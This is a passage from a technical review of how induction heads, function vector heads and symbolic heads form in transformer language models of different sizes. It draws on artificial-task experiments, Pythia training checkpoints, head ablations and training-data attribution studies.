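where $L_1$ and $L_2$ measure how incomplete each strategy is. The last term makes it costly to keep $a$ and $d$ together. If $d$ is larger and so slower to learn, in-context learning appears first. But with $\mu$ above zero, only the second strategy can bring the loss to zero, and it wins in the end. With $\mu = 0$ the two are equally good, and the faster one stays.

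The model implied that in-context learning could last if whatever made it slightly worse than memory were removed. In the original data, the example in the prompt and the character to be labelled were different drawings of the same character. When Singh and colleagues used the identical drawing for both, in-context learning persisted in the two-layer network and in a 12-layer one. A small change in the data, with no change in network size, determined which circuit the network kept.

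### One setting, two outcomes

Whether a model memorises or finds the general procedure also depends partly on chance. Kirsch and colleagues trained small models on different numbers of tasks, with 32 copies at each number that differed only in random seed. The final training losses fell into two clusters, one for models that had memorised and one for models that had found the general procedure, with almost none in between. Some runs began to find the general procedure at around 6,000 tasks, and all of them did with enough tasks. The transition was much smoother for tasks made from clothing pictures, so the split is not universal.

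Gibson and colleagues saw the same thing at their first threshold. Of 64 runs with 94 chains, some formed an induction head early and the others never did. A race between circuits would explain this, because near the threshold a small difference in the starting weights is enough to determine which circuit forms first. The threshold also varied from seed to seed.

The number of tasks varied in these two studies, but Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they varied model size in their addition experiments. A critical size can therefore mark a change in the probability that a component forms, instead of a minimum size for forming it. If 30% of runs at a certain size form a component, a researcher who trains three models at that size has a 34% chance ($0.7^3$) of seeing no success, and could conclude that the size is too small. Most studies of language models don't have enough compute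 for three runs at each size.

### From artificial tasks to language models

The numerical values of these thresholds do not apply to language models. They range from about 94 tasks to over 16,000, depending on the type of task, the training method and the size of the network. There is also no agreed way to count the tasks in ordinary text. Raventós and colleagues point out that it is unclear how to sort a text corpus into tasks or measure their diversity.

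The artificial data also leave out most of what a language model has to learn. A network trained only on regression can use all its capacity for regression, whereas a language model has to divide its capacity among grammar, facts and everything else in its training text. In Huang and colleagues' theory, this competition for capacity determined the critical width for rare tasks. A circuit that forms easily in a two-layer network with 64 entries in its residual stream might need a far larger language model, or might never be useful enough there to justify the capacity it takes up. The experiments could also underestimate how readily a component forms in a language model, because the component may help predict ordinary text in many ways that a narrow artificial task leaves out.

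Most of the experiments test reuse only within one family of tasks. A procedure that works for thousands of scrambled digit sets is general within that family, but nobody has tested whether it would also help with arithmetic or language. Hahn and Goyal's programs come closer to the variety of language, but even they share no grammar or vocabulary across documents.

It is also uncertain whether in-context learning fades in language models. In 2023, Singh and colleagues found the same rise and fall when they replaced the characters with token vectors from Meta's LLaMA models, but the task was still to match examples with labels. They suggest that language may delay the decline because it has very many distinct items, most of them rare. In their data, more classes slowed the decline, and a moderately skewed class distribution postponed it. With an extremely skewed distribution, in-context learning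 never appeared.

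## Pretraining runs followed at several model sizes

Artificial tasks let experimenters control what a network learns, but researchers can learn when a component forms in a language model only by following real training runs. They do this by examining checkpoints, copies of a model saved at intervals during training. If a component needs a minimum model size, it should be missing from every checkpoint of the smaller models, however long they trained. If size only speeds up learning, the component should form at every size, but sooner in larger models.

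### Induction heads in 34 transformers

In an early study of this kind, Olsson and colleagues (2022) followed 34 transformers of various sizes through training. In every model with at least two layers, induction heads formed abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. For the large models, this was 1–2% of the way through.

Over the same period, the token-loss difference grew from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, where it stayed for the rest of training. This value was about the same in small and large models. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

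The training loss also showed a bump, the only period in which its decline sped up. Most new abilities, such as arithmetic, would not visibly change the average loss because it covers so many kinds of token. The bump therefore suggests a broad change in the models' predictions.

The loss on individual tokens suggests what changed. In the opening paragraph of the first Harry Potter book, the models got much better at finishing the name "Dursleys" once it had occurred. They got worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. A head that continues earlier patterns would produce both effects.

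These results don't prove that induction heads cause the improvement. Olsson and colleagues note that the models might be learning to combine layers in general at this stage, which would allow induction heads and several other mechanisms to form together. The researchers had only about 15 checkpoints for the large models, so two changes could easily seem simultaneous. A constant token-loss difference also doesn't show that the mechanism stays the same, because predictions of the 50th token keep improving and it is probably harder to take another 0.4 off a loss that is already low.

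They therefore also changed the architecture. An induction head needs keys that contain information about the previous token, and normally an earlier layer has to supply it. In the modified models, each head $h$ could mix the two keys directly:

$$k_j^h \;\leftarrow\; \sigma(\alpha^h)\,k_j^h + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha^h)\big)\,k_{j-1}^h.$$

Training sets the number $\alpha^h$, and $\sigma$ converts it to a share between 0 and 1. At a share of 0.5, the key at each position contains equal parts of the current token's key and the previous one's. With this change, the improvement also appeared in one-layer models and came earlier in deeper ones, as it should if induction heads cause it. This is good evidence that the models had been limited by a lack of access to the previous token, although any other mechanism that needs the previous token would also benefit. The change made less difference in larger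 models, so it provides weaker evidence about them.

Ablation gave the strongest evidence that induction heads account for most in-context learning, but only for small models. In small attention-only models, removing the induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. In small models with MLP layers, the result is harder to interpret because in-context learning could also come from interactions between attention and MLP layers. For large models, the claim rests mainly on timing. The evidence that induction heads form at every size is much better, since testing this requires only a behavioural score at each checkpoint.

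### Whole circuits in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues extended this approach from one type of head to whole circuits. They used the Pythia models, which all trained on the same 300 billion tokens and have 154 public checkpoints each. They compared circuits in models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and measured performance alone in models of up to 12 billion. The four tasks were simple, and earlier researchers had already worked out how other models do them:

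| Task | Example prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect object identification (IOI) | "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" | "Mary", not "John" |
| Gendered pronoun | "So Paul is such a good cook, isn't" | "he", not "she" |
| Greater-than | "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" | any number above 32 |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | "are", not "is" |

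By the end of training, all models except the smallest performed about equally well on these tasks. Above a certain size, larger models also didn't learn them faster. Models improved at roughly the same rate from about 70 million parameters upwards on the pronoun task, and from about 160 million upwards on the greater-than task. On IOI, the models from 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learned fastest, while those with 6.9 and 12 billion were about as slow as the 160-million-parameter model.

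To see whether this limit came from the components, Tigges and colleagues found a circuit at each checkpoint with EAP-IG and scored its heads for four functions. Induction heads appeared in most models soon after 2 billion tokens, and the models learned the greater-than task immediately afterwards. Successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series ("Friday" after "Thursday"), formed at about the same time. Name-mover heads appeared between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the improvement on IOI. Copy-suppression heads, which lower the probability of names that have already occurred, appeared in the same period but developed at less regular speeds.

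Larger models may learn these tasks no faster than smaller ones because the necessary heads form no sooner in them. Tigges and colleagues note that this would fit the quantization model, since all Pythia models saw the most common patterns equally often. Path patching confirmed that the heads matter for the tasks, but the link between their formation and the speed of learning is inferred from timing.

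### The heads change but the algorithm stays

In the 160-million-parameter model, the attention heads responsible for a given function changed during training, although performance on the tasks hardly did. One name-mover head began to copy names after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. The main successor head lost its function near the end of training, just as another head gained it.

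To find out whether the method changed along with the heads, Tigges and colleagues measured three links in the IOI circuit:

1. Induction heads, and in most models duplicate-token heads (which attend to an earlier occurrence of the same token), supply information to S-inhibition heads.
2. S-inhibition heads direct the name-movers to the right name.
3. Name-mover and copy-suppression heads change the logits of the two names.

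In models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, path patching generally attributed more than 50% of the control over each step to these heads, and more than 70% for the last step. These percentages did not shift dramatically when individual heads changed function.

In this case the subroutine outlasts any component that carries it out. A list of a model's name-mover heads may be right for one checkpoint and wrong for another, even though the model still identifies the right name in the same way. But the test measures only whether the known links remain important. At 50%, other parts of the model could account for the rest of the effect and change unnoticed.

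Models of different sizes also used similar methods, with some variation. The larger models' circuits had duplicate-token heads, but the 160-million-parameter model's circuit did not. Heads of the same type can have different effects in models that do the same task. Copy-suppression heads made GPT-2 small worse at IOI by lowering its score for the right name, but they helped the Pythia models by lowering their score for the wrong one.

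Larger models tended to have larger circuits. The correlation between a model's size and the average number of components in its circuit was 0.6 for the pronoun task, 0.72 for both IOI and subject-verb agreement, and 0.9 for greater-than. With so few models, the lower values are weak evidence. Larger models also have more heads and layers to include, so a larger circuit doesn't necessarily take up a larger share of the model.

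The larger models' circuits were also more stable, generally overlapping more between checkpoints. Tigges and colleagues measured this overlap in the same way as Li and Subramani, so two circuits of 20 components each, with 15 in common, would score 15/25, or 0.6. The overlap fluctuated most in the models with 70 and 160 million parameters. The circuit for the pronoun task sometimes changed considerably even late in training.

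### A formula for when induction heads begin to form

All Pythia models were trained with the same batch size (the number of sequences per weight update) and context length (the number of tokens in each sequence), so comparing them can't show whether these settings affect when heads form. Aoyama and colleagues varied both settings while training transformers of 50, 125 and 350 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text. They also included six Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters.

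In each run, they tracked the highest prefix-matching score of any head. The score is flat at first, then rises quickly and levels off. They fitted three straight lines to these phases and took the point where the first two meet as the onset. For 35 models in which induction heads formed, the number of training tokens at onset was approximately

$$N = e^{13.26}\, B^{0.63}\, C^{0.38},$$

where $B$ is the batch size and $C$ the context length. The constant $e^{13.26}$ is about 574,000. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens per update, this gives

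$$574{,}000 \times 16^{0.63} \times 1{,}024^{0.38} \approx 574{,}000 \times 5.74 \times 13.9 \approx 46 \text{ million tokens}.$$

For Pythia's 1,024 sequences of 2,048 tokens, it gives

$$574{,}000 \times 78.8 \times 18.1 \approx 0.82 \text{ billion tokens}.$$

The second figure is 18 times the first, but reaching it takes about 390 updates instead of 2,800. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of updates before onset by about 23%, but each update uses twice as much text, so the number of tokens rises by 55%. The number of tokens needed for induction heads to form therefore holds only for a particular batch size and context length. Models that share these settings should begin to form them at similar token counts.

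The 0.82 billion figure is lower than the 2 billion tokens that Tigges and colleagues report for the same family, partly because it marks the start of the rise rather than the point at which the heads have become strong. The spacing of Pythia's checkpoints also contributes to the gap. The developers saved the models after 512 updates and next after 1,000, or about 1.1 and 2.1 billion tokens. A score that starts to rise at 0.82 billion tokens may still be low at the first of these checkpoints and already high at the second, so the heads seem to appear at about 2 billion. Olsson and colleagues' window of 2.5 to 5 billion differs from both figures because they chose it by how fast the token-loss difference was changing.

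### Does model size affect the onset?

When Aoyama and colleagues added model size to the formula, it made no significant difference (p = 0.97). The estimated effect was almost zero, but the 95% confidence interval for a model 100 times larger runs from 45% fewer updates to 78% more.

The paper says that the formula holds over more than three orders of magnitude in model size, but the models ranged from 50 million to 7 billion parameters, a factor of 140, or about two orders of magnitude. All the models above 350 million parameters came from Pythia, so their onset estimates depend on checkpoints saved after 256, 512 and 1,000 updates. These checkpoints are about a factor of two apart, so a smaller difference in onset between these models would be hard to see.

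The formula otherwise fits well, but the correlation of 0.986 between predicted and observed token counts overstates how well. The number of tokens is the number of updates multiplied by $B$ and $C$, so both counts rise with batch size and context length. A fairer test is to predict the number of updates for models not used in the fit. In five such tests, the formula explained 77–93% of the variation.

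How far the formula extrapolates is less certain. Aoyama and colleagues trained models with six combinations of batch size and context length, using three random seeds for each. Onset varied little between seeds, but the formula fitted to these runs had a somewhat different exponent for batch size (−0.47 for the number of updates, compared with −0.37 in the main fit). Onset may even get later again with contexts of several thousand tokens. They suggest this is because a head then has to find the right token among many more distractors, but they have not confirmed that explanation.

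Forming induction heads earlier doesn't necessarily make a model better. With the context fixed at 1,024 tokens, raising the batch size from 4 to 512 made induction heads form after fewer and fewer updates, but the final loss was lowest at a batch size of 64. With a fixed amount of text, larger batches leave fewer updates for learning everything else.

### How much repetition induction heads need

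Some runs never produced induction heads. With contexts of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no head in a 50-million-parameter model attended to the right token more than expected by chance. In natural text, more than 95% of passages this short contain no repeated pair of tokens, so the model has almost no opportunity to learn the pattern.

To separate the effect of repetition from that of context length, Aoyama and colleagues selected passages of the same length with and without repeated pairs. A higher share of passages with repeats made the score rise more steeply but did not clearly change when it began to rise. When only 30% of passages had repeats, no induction heads formed. The amount of text per update thus seems to determine when the heads begin to form, while repetition determines whether they form and how strong they become.

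They then generated artificial text in which they could control two quantities. The frequency of repetition is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the sequence. Its reliability is the share of those repeats that come before the same token as last time. Take the sequence

$$A\;\;B\;\;C\;\;D\;\;E\;\;F\;\;A\;\;B\;\;E\;\;F.$$

Four of the ten tokens are repeats, so the frequency is 0.4. Two of the repeats are reliable, because B follows A both times and F follows E both times. The other two are not, because C follows the first B but E follows the second, and nothing follows the final F. The reliability is therefore 0.5.

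Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on different combinations, using the token-pair statistics of real web text and imposing the two values on the second half of each sequence. The boundary between success and failure was roughly

$$\text{reliability} = 0.156 \times \text{frequency}^{-0.378}.$$

A repeated token must be followed by the same token as before about 37% of the time at a frequency of 0.1, and about 89% of the time at a frequency of 0.01.

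Reliability mattered more than frequency. Repeated pairs make up 9% of the text whether frequency is 0.9 and reliability is 0.1 or the two values are reversed, but induction heads formed only when reliability was 0.9. This makes sense, since at a reliability of 0.1, attending to the earlier occurrence and copying what came next gives the wrong answer nine times out of ten.

Two other properties of the text mattered near the boundary. At a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, the heads formed only when both were present. A few tokens had to be very common and most rare, as in natural language, and the tokens had to fall into categories whose members had similar successors. Neither property made a difference when there was much more or much less repetition.

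The boundary doesn't carry over directly to natural text. In the web text that Aoyama and colleagues used, passages of 64 tokens had an average frequency of 0.17 and a reliability of only 0.07, well below the boundary, yet models trained on such passages formed induction heads. This is probably because repetition in real text is uneven, whereas the artificial text spread its repeats evenly over all tokens. In real text, names and technical terms often recur with the same neighbours, while "the" can come before almost anything. Still, the experiments show that a network with enough layers and parameters for a component can fail to form it because the component is of too little use on its training data.

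### Tracing induction heads to training examples

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, worked in the opposite direction, starting from an induction head and looking for the training examples that helped it form. They used an influence function, which estimates how a measured quantity would change if one example had slightly more weight in training. For an example $z$, the influence is

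$$I(z) = -\,\nabla L(z)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla f.$$

$L(z)$ is the model's loss on the example $z$, $f$ measures how much the head raises the logit of the token it should copy, and $H$ describes the curvature of the loss. The gradients and the curvature are taken with respect to the head's own weights only. The influence is positive if the weight changes that lower the loss on $z$ also make the head copy better.

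The most influential examples were full of repetition and included XML files, LaTeX, program code and meaningless strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". To test whether these examples affected the induction heads, Chen and colleagues retrained Pythia models with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million parameters from the original settings. Withholding the most influential examples, at most about 10% of the text in the period under study, delayed or weakened the induction heads. Repeating those examples made the heads form faster. Withholding or repeating the same number of random examples had almost no effect.

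The influential examples changed how fast the induction heads formed, but the scores eventually reached similar levels with or without those examples. In the smallest model, the score continued to rise even when the experimenters withheld a random 95% of the examples for a time. Induction heads therefore don't depend on a few special documents, because repetition is so common in ordinary text that training on almost any large sample can produce them.

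The same kind of data helped at every size. Chen and colleagues had a language model describe the patterns in the 14-million-parameter model's most influential examples and write programs to generate more text like them. Adding this text raised the induction scores of all four models by 10% to 16%. Text derived from the 160-million-parameter model's own influential examples raised that model's score by only 3%.

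The token-loss difference grew more slowly when Chen and colleagues slowed the formation of induction heads, and faster when they sped it up. This is better evidence of a causal link than the coincidence in Olsson and colleagues' data, because the experimenters controlled the change. But text full of repetition could teach a model other ways to use earlier tokens, and Chen and colleagues accept that a hidden common cause remains possible. The result concerns only the token-loss difference, so few-shot accuracy could behave differently.

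### Timing and compensation in very small models

These experiments also give some information about models smaller than those covered by Aoyama and colleagues' formula. For each model, Chen and colleagues chose a training period that included the rise of its main induction head. By the end of these periods, the heads' scores were between 0.30 and 0.51.

| Pythia model | Attention heads | Period ended after update | Tokens by then |
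|---|---|---|---|
| 14 million parameters | 24 | 2,000 | 4.2 billion |
| 31 million | 48 | 1,200 | 2.5 billion |
| 70 million | 48 | 1,000 | 2.1 billion |
| 160 million | 144 | 800 | 1.7 billion |

The smaller the model, the later the period ended, even though all four models used the same batch size and context length. In the 14-million-parameter model, the steep rise ran from about update 1,200 to update 2,000, while the formula predicts an onset at update 390. So size may affect timing in very small models and stop mattering somewhere below 100 million parameters. This evidence is only suggestive, because the periods were chosen for another purpose and each is based on a single head.

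In the 14-million-parameter model, changing the data moved the induction heads' scores mostly in the same direction, by no more than about 0.1. In the 160-million-parameter model, some heads' scores fell sharply, one by 0.26, while others rose. Chen and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant heads, which can take over one another's functions.

They call this observation preliminary, and it is based on comparing only two models. It is consistent with the changes in name-mover and successor heads that Tigges and colleagues saw in a model of the same size. But Tigges and colleagues also found that circuits were more stable in models larger than 160 million parameters, so it is doubtful that functions move between heads more and more as models grow.

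### The limits of easy tasks

The only clear failure in the Pythia study was that the 70-million-parameter model never learned IOI. The 160-million-parameter model learned it from the same text, so there may be a critical size between the two, at least for this training set-up. It is unclear what the smaller model lacked. It has a narrower residual stream and 6 layers of 8 heads each, compared with 12 layers of 12 heads in the larger model. The known circuit needs about four attention layers in a row, for the previous-token, induction, S-inhibition and name-mover heads. Six layers should be enough, so depth alone probably doesn't explain the failure. The study had only one training run per size, so chance could also be part of the reason.

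The choice of the other tasks limits what the study could find. Tigges and colleagues picked tasks that small models can do, because a circuit is only meaningful if the model does the task. Any component these tasks need must therefore form in small models too. A component that first appears at 10 billion parameters would support tasks that the smaller Pythia models fail, and the study included no such tasks. Performance on SciQ, a harder set of science questions, followed a similar pattern across sizes, but this shows how fast the models learned, not which components they used. Tigges and colleagues expect that more complex tasks, which can be solved in more ways, might show different trends.

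Induction heads are also a special case because repetition occurs in almost every document, so a head that exploits it lowers the loss on many tokens. Induction heads appear early at every model size, as Huang and colleagues' theory would predict for such a useful feature, but this isn't evidence against critical sizes for less common components. Function vector heads, for example, appear later in training than induction heads, so we can't assume they are equally independent of model size.

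## Removing attention heads in small and large models

Induction heads form early in training in models of every size and help them predict repeated text. Few-shot accuracy may depend on other heads. To test this, researchers disable heads or copy their outputs into a different prompt, then compare the results in small and large models.

Behavioural tests had already suggested that size changes how a model uses examples. In *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*, Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the prompt, so that positive sentences were labelled "negative" and vice versa. They scored answers against the original labels, so a model that follows the examples should score well below 50%. The score of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. The original GPT-3 models, the largest with about 175 billion parameters, never scored clearly below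 chance. Among Google's PaLM models, which differ only in size, scores also tended to fall as size increased, to a low of 31%. But size was not enough, because no PaLM model scored below chance after further training on instructions. These experiments measured only outputs, so they could not identify which parts of the models were responsible.

### Function vectors

A function vector is a compact representation of a task, which certain attention heads produce when the prompt contains examples of that task. Todd and colleagues found that adding this vector to the residual stream can make a model do the task without any examples. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reported the same finding at about the same time.

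Todd and colleagues first averaged the whole residual stream at the last token over many prompts for the opposite of a word. Then they gave GPT-J a new word with no examples and added this average to the stream at layer 12. The model produced the opposite 24.3% of the time, so the stream contains some information about the task.

To get a stronger code, they took a small set $\mathcal{A}$ of the heads with the highest function vector scores. The function vector for task $t$ is the sum of these heads' average outputs on that task:

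$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar a^{\,t}.$$

Across six tasks, adding the averaged stream raised GPT-J's accuracy without examples from 5.5% to only 9.5%, while adding the sum of ten heads' outputs raised it to 57.5%. The averaged stream probably contains a lot of information unrelated to the task.

The method also worked in larger models. The percentages below count only questions that the model answers correctly when it has ten proper examples.

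| Model | Heads in the sum | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, 6 billion parameters | 10 | 5.5% | 57.5% | 39.1% | 90.8% |
| GPT-NeoX, 20 billion | 50 | 6.7% | 57.1% | 32.5% | 90.7% |
| Llama 2, 70 billion | 100 | 8.2% | 83.8% | 52.3% | 96.5% |

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model did best, but this is weak evidence for an effect of size. GPT-NeoX did no better than GPT-J, although it has over three times as many parameters. Llama 2 was also trained on more data than GPT-J (2 trillion tokens compared with 402 billion).

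Function vectors work best in the early and middle layers, and their effect drops sharply in the late ones. If the vector only raised the logits of the right words, it should still work near the end of the model. Todd and colleagues conclude that it triggers a computation in later layers, and they compare it to a reference that a program uses to call a function. On this reading, the heads select a subroutine and other parts of the model carry it out, but the experiments locate only the heads.

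The later computation also works in prompts that aren't formatted as worked examples. Todd and colleagues gave GPT-J sentences such as "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means", with a real word in place of x. The right antonym appeared in the next five tokens 0.3% of the time without the function vector and 67.7% with it. In 20 other prompt formats, function vectors raised average accuracy without examples from 6.2% to 40.0%, though the results varied widely between formats. Some vectors could also be added together to produce a vector for a combined task. These results suggest that the model has general procedures for these tasks and that the examples in a prompt help select one.

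### Removing each type of head

Adding a function vector is enough to make a model perform a task, but the model might normally use something else to do it. Yin and Steinhardt therefore removed attention heads from 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2 7B. They removed between 1% and 20% of each model's heads and measured accuracy on prompts with ten examples.

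They first checked that function vector heads and induction heads were different heads. The top 2% of heads by each score did not overlap in seven models and overlapped by 5–15% in the other five. Function vector heads also tended to be in slightly later layers. Four of the seven zeros are weak evidence, because the top 2% in those models is only one to three heads, and a single shared head would have meant an overlap of at least a third. The larger models give better evidence. In a model with 1,024 heads, an overlap of 5–15% means about one to three of the top 20 heads are the same.

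In the first set of ablations, removing function vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads did, especially in larger models. Removing induction heads still did more harm than removing random ones. As more heads were removed, the difference between the two types seemed to shrink, but by then the two sets of removed heads had many heads in common.

The second set controlled for this by keeping any head that ranked in the top 2% on the other score. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads. Removing function vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially, and the gap between the two effects again grew with model size. A model that kept its best function vector heads could still learn from examples reasonably well after losing many induction heads.

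This is also fairly good evidence of reuse. Yin and Steinhardt measured the damage on tasks they had not used to choose the heads, so the heads evidently do something that many tasks need. The tasks are all simple, though. Most have one-word answers, such as a country's currency or the past tense of a verb, and the results may not apply to tasks that take many steps.

### Why earlier studies favoured induction heads

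Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for most in-context learning. Yin and Steinhardt think they reached a different conclusion mainly because Olsson and colleagues measured the token-loss difference instead of few-shot accuracy.

Yin and Steinhardt found roughly the reverse when they used that measure. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads changed the token-loss difference more than removing function vector heads did. This makes sense because literal copying often helps on ordinary text, which contains few lists of worked examples. But this gap shrank as models grew, so the two types of head do not have neatly separate roles at every model size.

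In the models below 160 million parameters, removing either type of head affected the token-loss difference no more than removing random heads did, but the same kind of removal eliminated almost all in-context learning in Olsson and colleagues' small models. Those models had at most three layers and no MLPs, and the ablations held attention patterns fixed. Yin and Steinhardt used complete language models and let later heads respond to the removal. Either difference could explain the conflicting results, but neither study tested which one does.

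The choice of measure does not explain every earlier result. Crosbie and Shutova also measured few-shot accuracy and found that it fell when they removed induction heads. *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning* (Bansal et al., 2023) reported a similar effect in a model with 66 billion parameters. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that some of the removed heads were also function vector heads, which would fit the difference between their two sets of ablations. But their largest model is about a tenth the size of Bansal and colleagues', so they had to extrapolate to explain that result.

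### Does the answer depend on size?

Yin and Steinhardt conclude that function vector heads become more important relative to induction heads as models grow. The growing gap in accuracy is consistent with this, but a gap measured in percentage points can also grow because larger models start with higher accuracy. Suppose a small model answers 20% of questions correctly and a large one 60%, and removing function vector heads halves both scores. The small model loses 10 points and the large one loses 30, even though the heads are equally important to both. It would be fairer to compare drops as a share of each model's original accuracy.

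Another possible explanation is that larger models have more spare induction heads, so removing some of them does little harm. This seems less likely, because the largest ablations removed a fifth of all heads. In Pythia 6.9B that is about 205 heads, compared with about 20 in the top 2%.

The scores of the heads themselves don't show the same trend as the ablations. Induction scores were similar at all sizes, and function vector scores neither rose nor fell consistently. The models that stood out had little in common in size:

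| Model | Heads | Entries per head | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | 48 | 64 | Very low function vector scores |
| Pythia 1B | 128 | 256 | Markedly higher maximum score |
| Pythia 1.4B | 384 | 128 | Markedly higher maximum score |
| Pythia 2.8B | 1,024 | 80 | Function vector did not restore most of the accuracy |
| Llama 2 7B | 1,024 | 128 | Very low function vector scores |

The last two results come from different tests. For the Pythia 2.8B result, Yin and Steinhardt summed the outputs of the top 2% of heads and added the sum to the residual stream on prompts with shuffled answers. In the other models, this restored most of the accuracy they had with correct examples.

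Yin and Steinhardt suggest that the width of a head (the number of entries in its vectors) may matter more than the number of parameters. The two Pythia models with the highest scores have unusually wide heads for their size, while Pythia 2.8B has narrow ones. A wider head could encode the task in more detail. But Yin and Steinhardt call this evidence preliminary, and Llama 2 7B does not fit the pattern well because its heads are as wide as those of Pythia 1.4B.

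Some of the high scores may also have a simpler explanation. The function vector score measures what one head can do alone. If four heads carry the code together, each may raise the probability of the right answer by 0.10, but if 16 heads do the same work, each may raise it by only 0.025. A model with few, wide heads would then score higher without having a stronger mechanism. This could apply to Pythia 1B, which has only 128 heads, but it doesn't explain why the summed vector worked poorly in Pythia 2.8B.

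The main evidence for a critical size comes from Pythia 70M, where removing induction heads and removing function vector heads had similar effects on few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that this model may be too small for function vector heads to form. If so, the critical size would be around 100 million parameters, since they do not report unusually low scores for the next larger Pythia model.

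However, a model with low scores may still have the mechanism. Llama 2 7B also had very low scores, yet Todd and colleagues found that function vectors work in all three sizes of Llama 2 they tested. Even in Pythia 70M, adding the function vector restored most of the accuracy. The Pythia result is hard to interpret because the top 2% is only one head, and a small model may have little accuracy to restore. Training several copies of the 70-million-parameter model, some with fewer but wider heads, would help separate the effect of size from the effects of head width and chance.

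### How one type of head may turn into the other

Yin and Steinhardt also followed both types of head through eight checkpoints in each of the seven Pythia models. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000 (about 2 billion tokens), and function vector heads appeared at about step 16,000 (about 34 billion tokens). Induction scores rose sharply and then levelled off or fell slightly, while function vector scores kept rising slowly until the end of training. Induction heads appeared first at every model size, although eight checkpoints are too few to show small differences in timing.

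Few-shot accuracy began to improve at about step 1,000, long before the function vector heads appeared. So these heads may matter most in the finished model, but they can't explain the first gains unless they form before their scores rise. This could happen because the score depends on the model giving the right answer, and a head that signals "translate into French" can't raise the score much until the model has learned some French.

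Many of the heads that ended up with high function vector scores had high induction scores earlier in training, which fell as their function vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no heads that changed in the other direction, and they offer two conjectures to explain the shift.

Their first conjecture is that induction heads are an early version of function vector heads. Copying from earlier text is simple to learn and helps the model begin to perform few-shot tasks. Some heads then develop the more effective function vector method and gradually stop doing induction. The conjecture fits the order in which the heads appear and the small effect of removing pure induction heads from a trained model. It does not explain why some function vector heads have low induction scores throughout training.

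The one-way change is weaker support for this conjecture than it first appears, because induction heads form about 15,000 steps before function vector heads. A head that takes on both roles will therefore nearly always start with induction, even if induction does nothing to help the second role develop. Yin and Steinhardt propose testing the conjecture directly by suppressing induction heads during training and checking whether function vector heads still form.

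The second conjecture is that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. Their induction scores would fall because their attention is divided between several tasks, and their induction and function vector scores would be correlated because the heads still do some induction. Yin and Steinhardt's main objection is that removing function vector heads without high induction scores still does a lot of harm, which should not happen if the combination is what matters.

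This objection depends on the 2% cutoff in the control. Many function vector heads have fairly high induction scores without reaching the top 2%, so some of the supposedly pure ones could still do a little induction. The experiments support the first conjecture somewhat, but they don't rule out the second.

### Heads that follow an abstract pattern

*Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Yang, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) gives a more detailed account of what function vector heads may do. It tests models on short patterns of random tokens. In one example, the prompt contains "iac ilege iac" and "ptest yi ptest", followed by "ks ixe". The pattern is ABA, so the right continuation is "ks". The model can't get the answer by copying what followed "ixe" earlier, because "ixe" has not occurred before. Llama-3.1 70B, a 70-billion-parameter model from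 Meta, got 95% of these problems right after two examples.

Yang and colleagues propose that the model solves them in three stages:

1. Symbol abstraction heads, in early layers, compare the tokens within each example and mark each one by its role, A or B.
2. Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, use the earlier examples to predict which role comes next.
3. Retrieval heads, in later layers, find the token that has this role in the current example and promote it.

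To find the heads for the first two stages, the experimenters used a pair of prompts that have the same answer but follow different rules. The second prompt, "ilege iac iac", "yi ptest ptest" and "ixe ks", follows an ABB pattern. They copied a head's output from this prompt into the ABA prompt. If the head carries the word "ks", this should change nothing, because "ks" is the answer to both prompts. If the head carries the answer's role in the pattern, the model should expect B instead of A and favour "ixe".

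The score is how much patching raises the logit of "ixe" relative to the logit of "ks". If the two logits were 5 and 8 before patching and 6 and 7 afterwards, the difference would go from −3 to −1, for a score of 2. Patching at the last token of each complete example identifies symbol abstraction heads, and patching at the end of the prompt identifies symbolic induction heads. For retrieval heads, the two prompts follow the same rule but have different answers.

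Yang and colleagues then removed heads from Llama-3.1 70B in order of score. For all three types, the probability of the correct answer quickly fell to zero. In control runs, they had to remove almost all of the model's 5,120 heads to get the same drop. A large model can evidently lose most of its heads and still do this task if it keeps the right ones. The experiment tested only one simple task, so the other heads may still be useful for different tasks.

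The symbolic induction score correlated only weakly with the ordinary induction score (0.11) but strongly with the function vector score (0.86). Yang and colleagues conclude that symbolic induction heads and function vector heads are essentially the same. This fits Yin and Steinhardt's finding that few-shot accuracy depends mainly on function vector heads. But the correlation may overstate the match, because Yang and colleagues computed both scores on the same ABA and ABB problems, by patching the same heads at the same position. A comparison with function vector scores from other tasks, such as translation, would be a stronger test.

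When they instead measured function vector scores at the last token of each example, the scores correlated with symbol abstraction head scores (0.47) but hardly at all with symbolic induction head scores (0.06). This suggests that the model first computes a code for each example and then combines the codes at the end of the prompt.

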